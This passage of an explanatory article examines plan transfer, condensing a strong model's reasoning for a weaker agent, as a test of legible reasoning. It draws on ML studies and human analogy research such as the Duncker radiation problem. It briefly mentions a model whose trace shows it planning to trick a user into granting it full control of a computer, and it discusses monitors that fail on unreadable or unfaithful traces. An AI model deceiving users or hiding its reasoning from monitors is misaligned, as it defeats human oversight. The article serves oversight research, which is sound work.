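# Plan transfer to a weaker agent as a test of legible AI reasoning

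## What the test is and what it is meant to show

Plan transfer tests an AI system's reasoning by giving its main ideas to a less capable system. A strong model solves a problem, another model or a person condenses the solution into a short plan, and a weaker model attempts the same problem using that plan. If the weaker model succeeds where it previously failed, this seems to be evidence that the reasoning behind the plan was good and that others can follow it.

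In one school problem, a train 125 metres long takes 10 seconds to pass a man running at 15 km/h in the same direction, and the task is to find the train's speed. A model that can solve this divides 125 metres by 10 seconds, converts the resulting 12.5 metres per second to 45 km/h, and adds the runner's 15 to get 60 km/h. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-line plan for the problem that contains no numbers. The first line points to the difference in speed between the train and the man and its link with the passing time. The second repeats that this difference is the key and that it can be found from the passing time.

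Qu and colleagues give this plan as an example of one that is too short to be useful. In their experiments, models of the Qwen3 family attempted problems, OpenAI's stronger o4-mini condensed the attempts into plans, and a small model then tried the problems with a plan added to its prompt. Long, detailed plans raised accuracy on grade-school word problems if the solver was capable enough to use them, but short plans did not. The train plan gives the key idea, relative speed, but leaves the solver to convert the units and add the runner's speed back at the end. A strong solver does both easily, but a weak one may make a mistake and answer 45 or 27.5.

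Plans vary considerably between papers. The plan-writing instructions in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) allow two to ten steps and forbid the answer, any intermediate result and any number from the question. *HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used about twelve hints per problem on a set from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 20 of 29 problems with the hints and 6 without them. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the hints with the reference solutions in view, and human experts checked and rewrote them. The result therefore shows how much good hints can help a small model, but gives very little evidence about how GPT-5.2 reasons. Plan transfer can test a model's reasoning only if the plan comes from that model's own work.

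The strong agent is the model whose reasoning is being tested, and the weak agent is the less capable model that receives the plan. Papers also call them teacher and student, or provider and receiver.

### Reasoning models and why their working may be hard to read

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. It tries approaches, checks calculations and abandons those that fail, and the full text of this working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports average trace lengths from 686 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one model to 5,716 for another. The study had to leave out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the traces. Outsiders studying those models therefore see something closer to an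 extracted plan than to the full trace.

Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, a clear reasoning trace and a garbled one earn the same reward if they end in the same answer. The procedure therefore doesn't directly reward readable text.

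Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two tests to measure how this training affects reasoning traces. They cut traces short at successive points to see whether the model's answer depended on the missing text. They also gave the trace, with the answer removed, to a separate verifier model, once with the question and once without. If the verifier gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient by itself. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, dependence on the trace fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The results show that a model can get better at a task while its written reasoning becomes less informative. The pattern may not hold for larger systems, because the model was small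 and could learn many of the tasks about as well without written reasoning.

Readable reasoning matters most to people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. One proposed solution is for a human or machine monitor to read a model's reasoning trace for signs of misconduct. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the example of a model whose trace shows it planning to trick a user into granting it full control of a computer. The monitor will often be weaker than the model it watches, because no stronger one exists or running one on every trace would cost too much, and a weak monitor can only flag misconduct in reasoning it can follow.

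Much of the research on transfer aims to save money rather than to support oversight. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), the appeal of passing traces to weaker models is that the strongest model need not run for every answer. That use requires the weak agent to reach the right answer, but an overseer needs it to notice when the strong agent's answer is wrong.

### Five things "good reasoning" can mean

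*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' reasoning auditable, observes that the field has no agreed tools for measuring reasoning quality. This is partly because "good" can refer to at least five properties of reasoning, which the train problem is enough to distinguish.

The answer is correct if it is 60 km/h, however the model reached it. The reasoning is valid if its steps support the conclusion, whoever wrote them. A trace that multiplies the runner's 15 by four because the result looks plausible reaches the correct answer but is invalid. Reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. A model that saw this problem during training might recall "60" and then write out the derivation given above, so that every line is valid but none of it explains why the model gave that answer. Legibility is how well a given reader can follow the text, so it depends on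 both the text and the reader. The same derivation written in a computer encoding such as Base64 is still valid, but most people can't read it. Text is transferable if it helps another agent reach the result more often than it would have otherwise, so even the bare sentence "the answer is 60" transfers perfectly.

In real models too, a trace may influence the answer and still give a false account of how the model reached it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three models. An element that had appeared in over 99% of ordinary responses then appeared in fewer than 15% of those from the two Qwen models, so the text of a trace can steer the answer. But the earlier studies that *TRACE* collects found that models' explanations can misreport what led to an answer, and that reasoning models usually do not mention a hint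 they have used. A trace can also transfer without leading to a correct answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had several models share traces on medical calculations, with explicit statements of the answer removed. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to 66%, but some of the new agreement was on the same wrong answer.

### Who does the reading

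Researchers have not agreed on a definition of legibility, and the proposed definitions differ mainly in the reader they assume. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained models in prover-verifier games, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker one checks it. They tie legibility to how well weak verifiers can reject wrong solutions. Emmons and colleagues assume a human reader with the language abilities of the person who asked the question. A judge model scores from 0 to 4 how well that reader could follow the text, so reasoning that is confused or pursues wrong paths can still get full marks. Jose, in 2025, also used a judge model, but had it look for meaningless text. Roytburg and colleagues give part of a trace to a weaker model, let it continue, and record whether it reaches the correct answer.

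Different measures of legibility can give different verdicts on the same model. Emmons and colleagues scored the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 99.7% for legibility. When Roytburg and colleagues ranked twelve models by how much their traces helped weaker models, it came eleventh. The two groups used partly different tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but both could be right. Emmons and colleagues score missing steps separately, as coverage (96.7% for this model), and count a step as missing only if a person with the user's expertise would need it. The weaker models that read the traces for the ranking had between one and four billion parameters, and may need steps that an expert would consider trivial.

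The definitions also give different results for a trace that is easy to read but wrong throughout. It is fully legible under the human-reader definition, but under the verifier definition it is legible only if a weak checker can tell that it is wrong. It gets no score on the continuation measure, because Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer only on problems that the strong models had answered correctly.

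### The argument for the test

The idea that successful transfer is a mark of good reasoning has several sources. One is research on teaching. Hossain and colleagues cite studies of human tutoring and treat the small model as a pupil with partial knowledge, and as early as the 1980s Donald Michie wanted machine learning to produce results that could teach people. Another is explainable AI, the effort to make AI outputs understandable, where Pal and colleagues hold that an explanation should lead a new reader to the intended conclusion. The use of a weak reader comes from work on oversight. Qu and colleagues go furthest, because they define a good plan as one that raises the solver's expected accuracy. Under that definition, successful transfer is the criterion for a good plan rather than evidence of one, regardless of whether the original reasoning was sound.

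For transfer to count as evidence, something like the following argument has to work.

1. A plan that carries the reasoning behind a solution lets another agent redo the solution.
2. The weak agent fails without the plan and cannot fill the gaps in the reasoning by itself.
3. Given the plan, the weak agent reaches the result.
4. So its success comes from the plan.
5. So the plan is legible to the weak agent, and the reasoning it came from is sound.

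The argument is not valid as it stands. It assumes that if a plan carries the reasoning, another agent can use it to redo the solution. It follows that if the weak agent cannot redo the solution, the plan did not carry the reasoning. Concluding from the weak agent's success that the plan did carry the reasoning requires the much stronger claim that only such a plan would let the agent succeed. Any plan that gives away the answer refutes that claim. Banning such plans helps, but a plan can also improve the weak agent's chances by ruling out wrong approaches while carrying little of the reasoning.

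Even the weaker claim is doubtful. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, drew strategies from human and model solutions to 4,895 hard mathematics problems and gave them, one at a time, to two small models. The strategies that appeared most often in the source solutions were not reliably the ones that helped. Human solutions in particular tend to be brief and rely on unwritten steps. A plan can thus come from good reasoning and still fail when a particular reader tries to use it. Liang and colleagues also count a strategy as working whenever it raises the success rate, without requiring the model to follow it step by step, so a success may depend partly on reasoning that was never in the plan.

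The test therefore depends most on the premise that a weaker agent is less able to fill gaps in a plan. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this premise. It gave a strong and a weak agent the same skill, a reusable written procedure for a type of task. In the motivating example, the strong agent added inspection and checking steps that the procedure left out, while the weak agent skipped them and failed. The premise looks weaker on easier problems. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) reports that even a model with half a billion parameters found a valid plan for most problems in a set of high-school mathematics, and went wrong mainly in carrying it out. When such an agent succeeds with a borrowed plan, the plan may have contributed little.

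The premise also fails if the receiving model is capable enough. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, gave models sketches of at most 25 words for olympiad-level problems. With a sketch, GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable proof in 162 of 171 runs within its first block of computation. GPT-5.5 is a strong model, and the sketches came from verified reference solutions, but the result shows that a capable model can need very little text because it supplies nearly all the reasoning itself.

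The premise is safest for problems where the weak agent can carry out each step but cannot find the plan on its own. In those cases, though, success is evidence only about the plan, because the weak agent redid the detailed work. The result doesn't reveal any errors the strong agent made in its own version of that work.

The inference that the plan caused the success is easier to defend, because an experiment can check it. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), a study of models that write code for graphics processors, kept prompt length fixed and compared a strong model's plans with the weak model's own. The strong model's plans still raised the success rate. They helped more when both models came from the same family, perhaps because models with similar training can read each other's plans more easily. A human overseer has no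 such advantage, which is a reason to interpret the conclusion's phrase "legible to the weak agent" literally.

Soundness is harder to test than legibility because the weak agent sees only a plan made from the original reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Suppose the strong agent got 60 km/h by multiplying 15 by four, and a competent summariser wrote the plan "find the relative speed first". The plan would transfer well even though the original reasoning was unsound. Something similar could have happened in Qu and colleagues' experiments, since the model that condensed the attempts into plans was stronger than the models that made them and may have added some of its own insight.

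## How to state and score the test

To measure plan transfer, an experimenter has the weak agent attempt the same problems with the plans and under several control conditions, then compares its success rates. The meaning of a high score depends on who writes the plans, how detailed they are, which problems they cover and how capable the weak agent is.

### Writing and using the plan

The extractor, the model or person that condenses a trace into a plan, can be the strong agent itself. The test then measures how well the agent summarises as well as how well it reasons, and a model can be good at one but poor at the other. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had five models write skills from the same records of past attempts and measured how much each skill helped. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 solved more than any other model unaided, yet its skills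 produced the smallest average gain, 1.7 percentage points. Skills from the much lighter Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite produced the largest, 5.9 points. A plan that fails to transfer may therefore be a bad summary of good reasoning.

A stronger third model or a human editor may instead add insight that was not in the trace. One check is to have the same extractor write a second plan from the problem alone. If that plan transfers just as well, the trace added nothing that the extractor could not supply.

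The plan's level of detail also affects the result. In the train problem, a plan could mention only relative speed, list the operations in order, or also state that the relative speed is 45 km/h. Each addition makes success more likely but leaves the weak agent less to work out. Testing plans with two or three levels of detail from the same reasoning shows how much help the weak agent needs.

An experimenter can test a plan on the problem it came from or on new problems of the same kind. Huang, Xu and colleagues used new problems. They split each set of tasks in half, extracted skills from attempts at one half and measured the gain on the other. This rules out copying an answer, and it reveals plans that are too specific. Suppose the next train passes a cyclist who is riding towards it. A plan that ends with "add the other speed" now gives the wrong result, because the solver has to subtract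 the cyclist's speed to get the train's. The advice to "find the relative speed first" still works. But success on new problems is weaker evidence about any one trace, since general advice about a type of task can raise scores even if it came from a flawed solution. To test whether a particular trace is readable, the experimenter needs the original problem and safeguards against copying.

The weak agent must also be allowed to keep working after it reads the plan, because a plan that leaves out the answer is useless otherwise. *Reasoning that Travels* compared a setting where the receiving model had to answer immediately from the text in front of it with one where it could reason further first. Answering immediately measures what the text already contains.

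### Accuracy and agreement

The experimenter can measure accuracy by comparing the weak agent's answer with the known correct answer, or agreement by comparing it with the strong agent's answer. Agreement does not require an answer key, which makes it attractive for problems that only the strong agent can solve, where oversight is hardest.

Pal and colleagues scored both agreement and accuracy. They measured agreement by consistency, which is how often different models give the same answer after reading the same trace. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, consistency among five models reading its traces rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but those models' accuracy barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Someone who saw only the consistency score would have thought the traces had become much more useful.

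Two models can also agree when no information has passed between them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied an older test from explainable AI, in which an explanation counts as good if it helps a reader predict another model's outputs, including its mistakes. The model sorted texts into classes, and the researchers chose test items so that it was wrong on half of them. A reader that always gave the correct class would therefore match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models that saw only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or model outputs, matched it more than 70% of the time, which means they reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes. A high rate of agreement with a plan therefore means little until the experimenter has measured agreement without one.

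*Reasoning that Travels* uses agreement among several weak agents as a sign that the strong agent can stop writing, but the weak agents may agree and still be wrong.

### The transfer gain

The same rise in a success rate means more when the two agents started close together than when they were far apart. The transfer gain therefore expresses the improvement as a share of the gap between them:

G = (P_plan − P_control) / (P_strong − P_control)

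P_plan is the share of problems the weak agent solves with the plan, P_control is the share it solves in a control condition, and P_strong is the strong agent's share on the same problems. G is 0 if the plan does no better than the control, and 1 if it brings the weak agent up to the strong agent's level. A negative value means the weak agent did worse with the plan, and values above 1 are also possible. In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, weak models sometimes outperformed the models that had written their plans, mainly because they followed the plans cautiously and produced correct programs where the stronger models took risks to gain speed.

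The formula has the same form as "performance gap recovered", a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the reverse situation, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the strong model trains on the weak supervisor's labels, and that the measure divides the strong model's lead over the supervisor by the lead it would have had after training on correct labels. Researchers have since found several problems with this ratio, and these problems also apply to G.

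The ratio is unstable when the weak model scores close to the strong ceiling. In one mathematics experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. Variants of the training method that scored between 12.0% and 21.8% had ratios between 7% and 127%, so each point of accuracy moved the ratio by about 12 points. If the weak model scores above the ceiling, the denominator is negative and an improvement lowers the ratio. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one weak model scored 89.4% against a ceiling of 89.1%, and the paper treats the ratio as invalid in such cases.

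Comparing G between weak agents is also difficult, because each agent has a different denominator. A gain of 10 points gives G = 0.2 if the gap is 50 points and G = 0.5 if it is 20. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in the ratio across weak models were not informative, and used plain accuracy instead. Anyone who reports G should give the three rates too.

### The controls

A control with no plan shows what the weak agent can do alone, but removing the plan changes both the content and the length of the prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about skills. A control with a plan of equal length for another problem changes only the content.

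*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) used a control of this kind. Nine model configurations attempted 56 data-science tasks with a model-written skill, with no skill, or with a guide to setting up office supplies. The guide had the same format as the skill and was within 1% of its length. The models passed 68.3% of the tasks with no skill, 66.9% with the office guide and 67.5% with the real skill. Whether the skill appears to help or hurt slightly depends on the control, but neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

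An irrelevant plan may itself do harm, and Huang warns against treating the office guide as a harmless placebo. In the CUDA study, every model did worse when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that plans were based on information about the wrong programs. If an irrelevant plan lowers the weak agent's performance below its unaided level, P_control is too low, which makes G too high. It is safer to run and report both controls.

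Another control gives the weak agent only the strong agent's answer. If the answer is a number, the weak agent will get a near-perfect score without receiving any reasoning. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with their classification tasks. They replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that readers would have to rely on the explanations. They then added a baseline that only revealed the class behind each label (for instance, that "Class_0" meant "surgeon"). This baseline beat every real explanation method in the comparison, although it contained nothing about how the model worked. If the answer is a proof or a working program, giving it alone helps much less, and a plan that scores higher than the bare answer has contributed something more.

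The natural next step is to remove the answer from the plan and test again. Pal and colleagues did this to full traces, using a separate model to remove the answers. Qu and colleagues gave their plans to a model without the problem and required it to fail all 16 attempts. This check catches a plan that states the final answer, but it can miss one that contains most of the solution. For example, a model given only "the relative speed is 45 km/h" cannot work out that the answer is 60, but if it also has the problem, it needs only one addition to get there.

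*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) keeps explanations that leak the answer but analyzes them separately. It groups explanations by whether a reader can get the answer from the explanation alone, computes the average gain within each group, and averages the two results with equal weight. Otherwise the leaking group would dominate, because even explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. The paper does not count leakage as a defect in itself, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious.

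Planting an error in the plan tests whether the weak agent follows it. In the train problem, the experimenter could change the last step from adding the runner's speed to subtracting it. A weak agent that follows the plan will answer 30 km/h. One that still answers 60 has either noticed the error or ignored that step, so its success with the original plan is weak evidence that it could read the plan. The error should be hard to spot from style alone. Roytburg and colleagues, who planted errors in full traces to test weak monitors, had a larger model insert a wrong answer midway and carry it through to the end with as few edits as possible. They kept only the altered traces that stayed within 15% of the original length, avoided telltale words such as "incorrect" and reached the new answer coherently.

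### An invented example

The invented numbers below show how the controls change the score. A strong agent has solved 100 problems, and a weak agent attempts the same 100 under four conditions.

| What the weak agent receives (invented data) | Problems solved | G, measured against the irrelevant plan |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 30 | – |
| Irrelevant plan of equal length | 33 | 0 |
| Real plan | 72 | 39/67 = 58% |
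| Real plan with stated answers removed | 48 | 15/67 = 22% |

The strong agent solved every problem, so P_strong is 100 out of 100, which is 67 points above the score with the irrelevant plan. The real plan closes 39 of those 67 points. With the stated answers removed, it closes only 15, so more than half of the apparent transfer depended on those answers.

The weak agent may not have copied the answer in all 24 lost cases. A sentence that states the answer may also contain the last step of the reasoning, so deleting it can leave the plan incomplete. Deleting a similar amount of other text from the same plans would show how much damage deletion does by itself. The 22% figure could also be too high if some plans still imply their answers.

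The totals also don't show how many problems the plan made worse. If the total rises from 33 to 48, the plan could have helped on 15 problems and hurt on none, or helped on 35 and hurt on 20. Chance alone would almost never produce the first result, but it would produce a split at least as uneven as the second about 6% of the time. Huang counted both kinds of change for each skill and found one version that helped on 20 task-model pairs and hurt on 19.

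### How weak the weak agent should be

G is informative about the plan only if the weak agent has room to improve and can use help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a very weak model solves 2 of the 100 problems with an irrelevant plan and 3 with the real one. G is 1/98, or about 1%, and nobody can tell whether the plan was unreadable or the model couldn't do the arithmetic. A much stronger model might solve 95 with the irrelevant plan and 97 with the real one. G is then 2/5, or 40%, based on a difference of only two problems.

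Qu and colleagues note a similar difficulty in training a model to write plans. They reward the plan writer with the solver's success rate, so a solver that always or never succeeds gives good and bad plans the same reward. In the CUDA study, replacing real plans with an empty template of the same length made weak models do worse but hardly affected strong models, whose success rates were near the upper end. If a solver does equally well with an empty plan, its success rate can't be used to measure the quality of a real one.

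A model's size is a poor guide to whether it is weak enough, because how well a model performs depends on the task. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that served as a weak agent in *Reasoning that Travels*, solved 63% of a multiple-choice knowledge test by itself but only 10% of a set of logic puzzles. The lowest-scoring strong agent on each test reached 76% and 80%, so SmolLM3 trailed by about 12 points on the knowledge test and 69 on the logic puzzles.

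The experimenter should first measure the weak agent's unaided success on the chosen problems, and ideally check that it can carry out the individual steps, such as converting 12.5 metres per second to km/h, so that only the plan is missing. Keeping only the problems that the weak agent failed once is risky because models' results vary between attempts, and the agent will solve some of those problems on a second try without any plan. The control condition therefore has to use fresh attempts.

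Using several weak agents as readers shows whether a result depends on the reader. Roytburg and colleagues ranked strong agents using two weak readers of different ability, and the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The size of the benefit may vary more between readers. In the experiments of Poché and colleagues, explanations gave small gains to three of the four models that read them, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse with them.

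### Problems that the strong agent got wrong

The invented example, like Roytburg and colleagues' measure of transfer, leaves out problems that the strong agent got wrong. Only 1,761 of the 7,033 problems in their study were solved by all twelve strong agents. The restriction makes the comparison between strong agents fair, but it removes most of the hard problems.

It also inflates P_strong if the strong agent attempted each problem only once, because some of its successes were lucky. On a second run, it might solve only 92 of the 100 problems. The denominator in the example would then fall from 67 to 59, and G would rise from 58% to 66% with no change in the weak agent's results.

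The most serious loss is that the test cannot show what the weak agent does with a plan that leads to a wrong answer. On problems that the strong agent solved, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing. Suppose the invented experiment also includes 40 problems that the strong agent got wrong. With an irrelevant plan, the weak agent solves 6 of them and gives the strong agent's wrong answer on 4. With the real plan, it solves 2 and gives the strong agent's wrong answer on 26.

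Over all 140 problems, the weak agent's agreement with the strong agent rises from 37 to 98. An overseer without an answer key could not tell that 26 of the 98 matching answers are wrong. An answer key does not fully solve this problem if the experimenter looks only at G. The weak agent's correct answers rise from 39 to 74, and the strong agent has 100, so G is 35/61, or 57%. That is almost the same as the 58% from the solved problems alone, even though the weak agent has adopted most of the strong agent's mistakes.

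Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling the errors of the model under study, so that a reader who merely solves the task well no longer looks like one who has learned from the explanation. In a plan-transfer test, the experimenter can do the same and score those problems separately, counting how often the weak agent repeats the error, finds the correct answer, or does neither.

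## When an abstract solution transfers between people

Psychologists have run tests much like plan transfer on people since about 1980. Students read one problem and its solution, then attempt a different problem with the same abstract solution. A control group sees only the second problem. The two problems share no objects or numbers, so nobody can succeed by copying the answer.

### The radiation problem and the fortress

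The best-known problem in this research comes from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A certain kind of ray will destroy the tumour if it arrives all at once at high intensity, but at that intensity it also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through. At low intensity the ray harms neither. The task is to find a way to destroy the tumour with the rays while sparing the healthy tissue.

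One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time. Each ray is too weak to harm the tissue along its path, but together they are strong enough to destroy the tumour where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, both after prompting, while 40% suggested some kind of operation.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) presents a military story with the same structure. A dictator rules a small country from a fortress at its centre, and roads run outward from the fortress. A general's army could capture the fortress if all of it attacked at once, but the dictator has mined the roads so that small groups can pass safely and a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress together.

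In the first experiment, students thought aloud as they worked on the radiation problem. Those who had read the story could look back at it and were told to use it as a hint. All ten of them found the converging-rays solution, three only after a reminder to go back to the story. None of the ten control students found it. The experimenter had questioned the students as they worked, which might have steered them, so Gick and Holyoak repeated the test with printed booklets and larger groups. This time 76% of the students with the fortress story gave a full or partial version of the solution, compared with 8% of those without a story.

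### Having a plan and noticing that it applies

The students in both experiments knew that the story was supposed to help. To test how much this mattered, Gick and Holyoak had students memorise three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, as part of what looked like a memory experiment. They then gave the students the radiation problem. Of the 12 who also got a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 without the hint found it, and probably just one of those had used the story. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

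In another experiment the students read only one story and tried the problem before and after the hint. Among the 37 who read the fortress story, 43% had the solution before the hint and 76% after it. Ten others read an unrelated story about twins, which has the same role as the irrelevant plan in a plan-transfer test. One had solved the problem before reading the story, and none of the others solved it afterwards, even with the hint. The group was small, but its results suggest that a hint helps little unless it points to something useful.

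In *The Use of Diagrams in Analogical Problem Solving*, Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak (2001) put the typical success rates in this research at about 10% with no story, 30% with the fortress story, and 80% with the story and a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

A reader therefore needs to notice that an old solution is relevant and be able to apply it. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) divides the process into four steps. The solver forms a mental representation of each problem, selects the old problem as possibly relevant, matches its parts to those of the new one, and extends the match to produce a solution. A hint to use the old problem means the solver doesn't have to do the second step alone.

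An experimenter who puts a plan in a weak agent's prompt also removes the need to notice that the plan is relevant. Plan transfer should therefore be compared with the 80% human result rather than the 30%, and the test measures only whether the agent can apply a plan. An agent that has to pick the right skill from a large collection must also notice which one fits, and a high transfer gain is little evidence that it can.

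Whether people notice that an earlier case applies depends heavily on surface resemblance, meaning shared features that have no bearing on the solution. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) conclude in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people are reminded of earlier situations mostly by features such as similar characters and settings. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* reports that the kind of similarity that brings an earlier case to mind differs from the kind that helps people reason from it.

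When the surface resemblance is strong, people can transfer a solution without any hint. Holyoak and Koh recruited psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students tried to work out how to repair the broken filament of a sealed lightbulb with a laser. A laser strong enough to fuse the filament would also crack the glass. Of these 21 students, 81% suggested using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of 10 students whose textbooks did not cover the radiation problem. Lasers are much more like X-rays than armies are, which is the most likely reason that so many more people made the connection.

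### How a solution maps onto a new problem

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, from the early 1980s, describes what carries over in an analogy. It distinguishes the attributes of single objects, such as the thickness of a fortress wall, from relations between objects, such as one surrounding another. It also includes higher-order relations, which connect relations to each other, as when one event causes or prevents another.

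An analogy pairs each object b in the familiar situation with an object t in the new one. A relation that holds between two familiar objects should then hold between their partners:

R(b₁, b₂) → R(t₁, t₂)

Attributes need not carry over. The theory also holds that people prefer to match systems of relations connected by causes or other constraints, rather than isolated relations. In the fortress story, the important system is the chain of reasons that leads the general to divide the army.

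Gick and Holyoak set out the correspondence between the two problems line by line. In condensed form it runs as follows.

| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|
| The fortress is at the centre of the country. | The tumour is inside the body. |
| The general wants to capture it with an army. | The doctor wants to destroy it with rays. |
| The whole army cannot attack along one road. | High-intensity rays cannot travel along one path. |
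| One small group is too weak to capture it. | One low-intensity ray is too weak to destroy it. |
| The general divides the army into small groups. | The doctor divides the rays into weak rays. |
| The general places the groups on different roads. | The doctor places the weak rays around the body. |
| The groups converge on the fortress together. | The weak rays converge on the tumour together. |

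The first four lines on the right describe the problem, and the solver has to produce the last three. The first line pairs the fortress with the tumour because each lies in the middle of something. The second pairs the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. The solver can then substitute these partners into "divide(general, army)" on the fifth line to get "divide(doctor, rays)". The last two lines follow in the same way.

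The match is imperfect. Mines would destroy the army if it all took one road, but in the medical problem the rays themselves do the damage. A more abstract description, such as "a direct approach at full strength is impossible", removes this mismatch, but a description that is too abstract no longer contains enough to suggest a solution. Gick and Holyoak propose that the best level of abstraction is the one at which the two problems correspond most closely. A plan written for one problem may therefore be at the right level for some new problems but not for others.

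The solver may also have to change the solution to fit the new problem. A general can order an army to split up, but a doctor who wants several weak rays may need several machines. Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat this adaptation as distinct from mapping. A weak agent could fail at either, and an evaluator couldn't tell which from its final answer alone.

### Comparing cases and stating the principle

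Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that giving people a story's abstract content did little to help them notice that the story was relevant. They tested this with a single story, asking some readers to summarise it, giving others a statement of the principle behind it, and giving others a diagram.

Using two stories worked better than using one. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a fire by having people surround it and throw their buckets of water at the same time. When students described how the two stories were alike, they often formed a schema, a mental structure holding what the problems and their solutions have in common. The better the schema in a student's description, the more likely the student was to solve the radiation problem. The stated principle and the diagram were also very helpful to students who read both stories, although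 they had done little for those who read only one.

The principle was close to what this research now calls an extracted plan. It was that when a large force cannot be applied directly, applying many smaller ones at the same time from different directions may work as well. A student project repeated Gick and Holyoak's test of this principle with 175 people online, and Boyce and colleagues included it in a 2023 collection of replications. All participants read both stories. Before any hint, 39% of those who also read the principle solved the radiation problem, compared with 14% of those who did not.

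Two stories may help simply because they give people more examples. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested this by giving two groups the same two stories and asking only one group to compare them. Before the hint, 47% of the group that compared the stories solved the radiation problem, and 16% of the other group did. After the hint, the totals were 68% and 74%. Comparing the stories helped students notice the connection, but those who had not compared them applied the solution just as well once they knew to use it.

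A similar pattern appears in the diagram experiments of Pedone and colleagues. Students studied a series of drawings in which one large arrow gave way to several small arrows pointing at a centre. Only 15% solved the radiation problem without a hint, and 70% had solved it after the hint. In a later experiment, other students saw the same drawings with the principle written underneath. Of these students, 45% solved the problem before the hint and 70% in total. Each group had 20 students, so these figures are rough, but the principle seems to have helped students notice that the drawings were relevant without changing how many eventually solved the problem.

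In a plan-transfer test, a stated principle could therefore add nothing to a weak agent's score when the experimenter supplies the plan with the problem, yet be very useful to an agent that has to recognise for itself when the plan applies.

Pedone and colleagues also animated the arrows to move towards the centre, which raised the success rate before the hint to 55% and the total to 90%. Animating the arrows to move outward did not help. The total was 10%, about the same as the 11% for students who saw no diagrams. The outward arrows were a good control because they had the same format and almost the same appearance as the inward ones, and differed only in the relation they depicted.

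An abstract principle often fails to improve transfer when it is the only information available. Chen, Yanowitz and Daehler (1995) start from this finding in *Constraints on Accessing Abstract Source Information*. They found that children could use a principle more easily when they were also given concrete instances of it.

### Labels that name the purpose of a step

Extracted plans usually list the main stages of a solution. Their closest human counterpart is probably the subgoal label, a short phrase in a worked example that names what a group of steps achieves. Richard Catrambone studied such labels in the 1990s, including in *The Subgoal Learning Model* (1998).

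Some of this work used probability problems in which students had to find an average. The worked examples first calculated a total by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results. One version labelled these steps as finding the total, and another gave the same calculations without the label. The new problems required a different way of finding the total, and students who had studied the labelled version were better at adapting the procedure.

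Catrambone proposes that a label encourages learners to treat the steps as a group and work out why they belong together. They then remember a goal that they can reach by other means, rather than a fixed sequence of calculations. In the train problem, "find the relative speed" is such a goal, while "add the runner's speed to it" is a calculation that gives the train's speed only if the train and the runner are moving in the same direction. If this explanation is right, a plan should include the purpose of each stage, particularly if the weak agent will use it on new problems.

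### How common is transfer?

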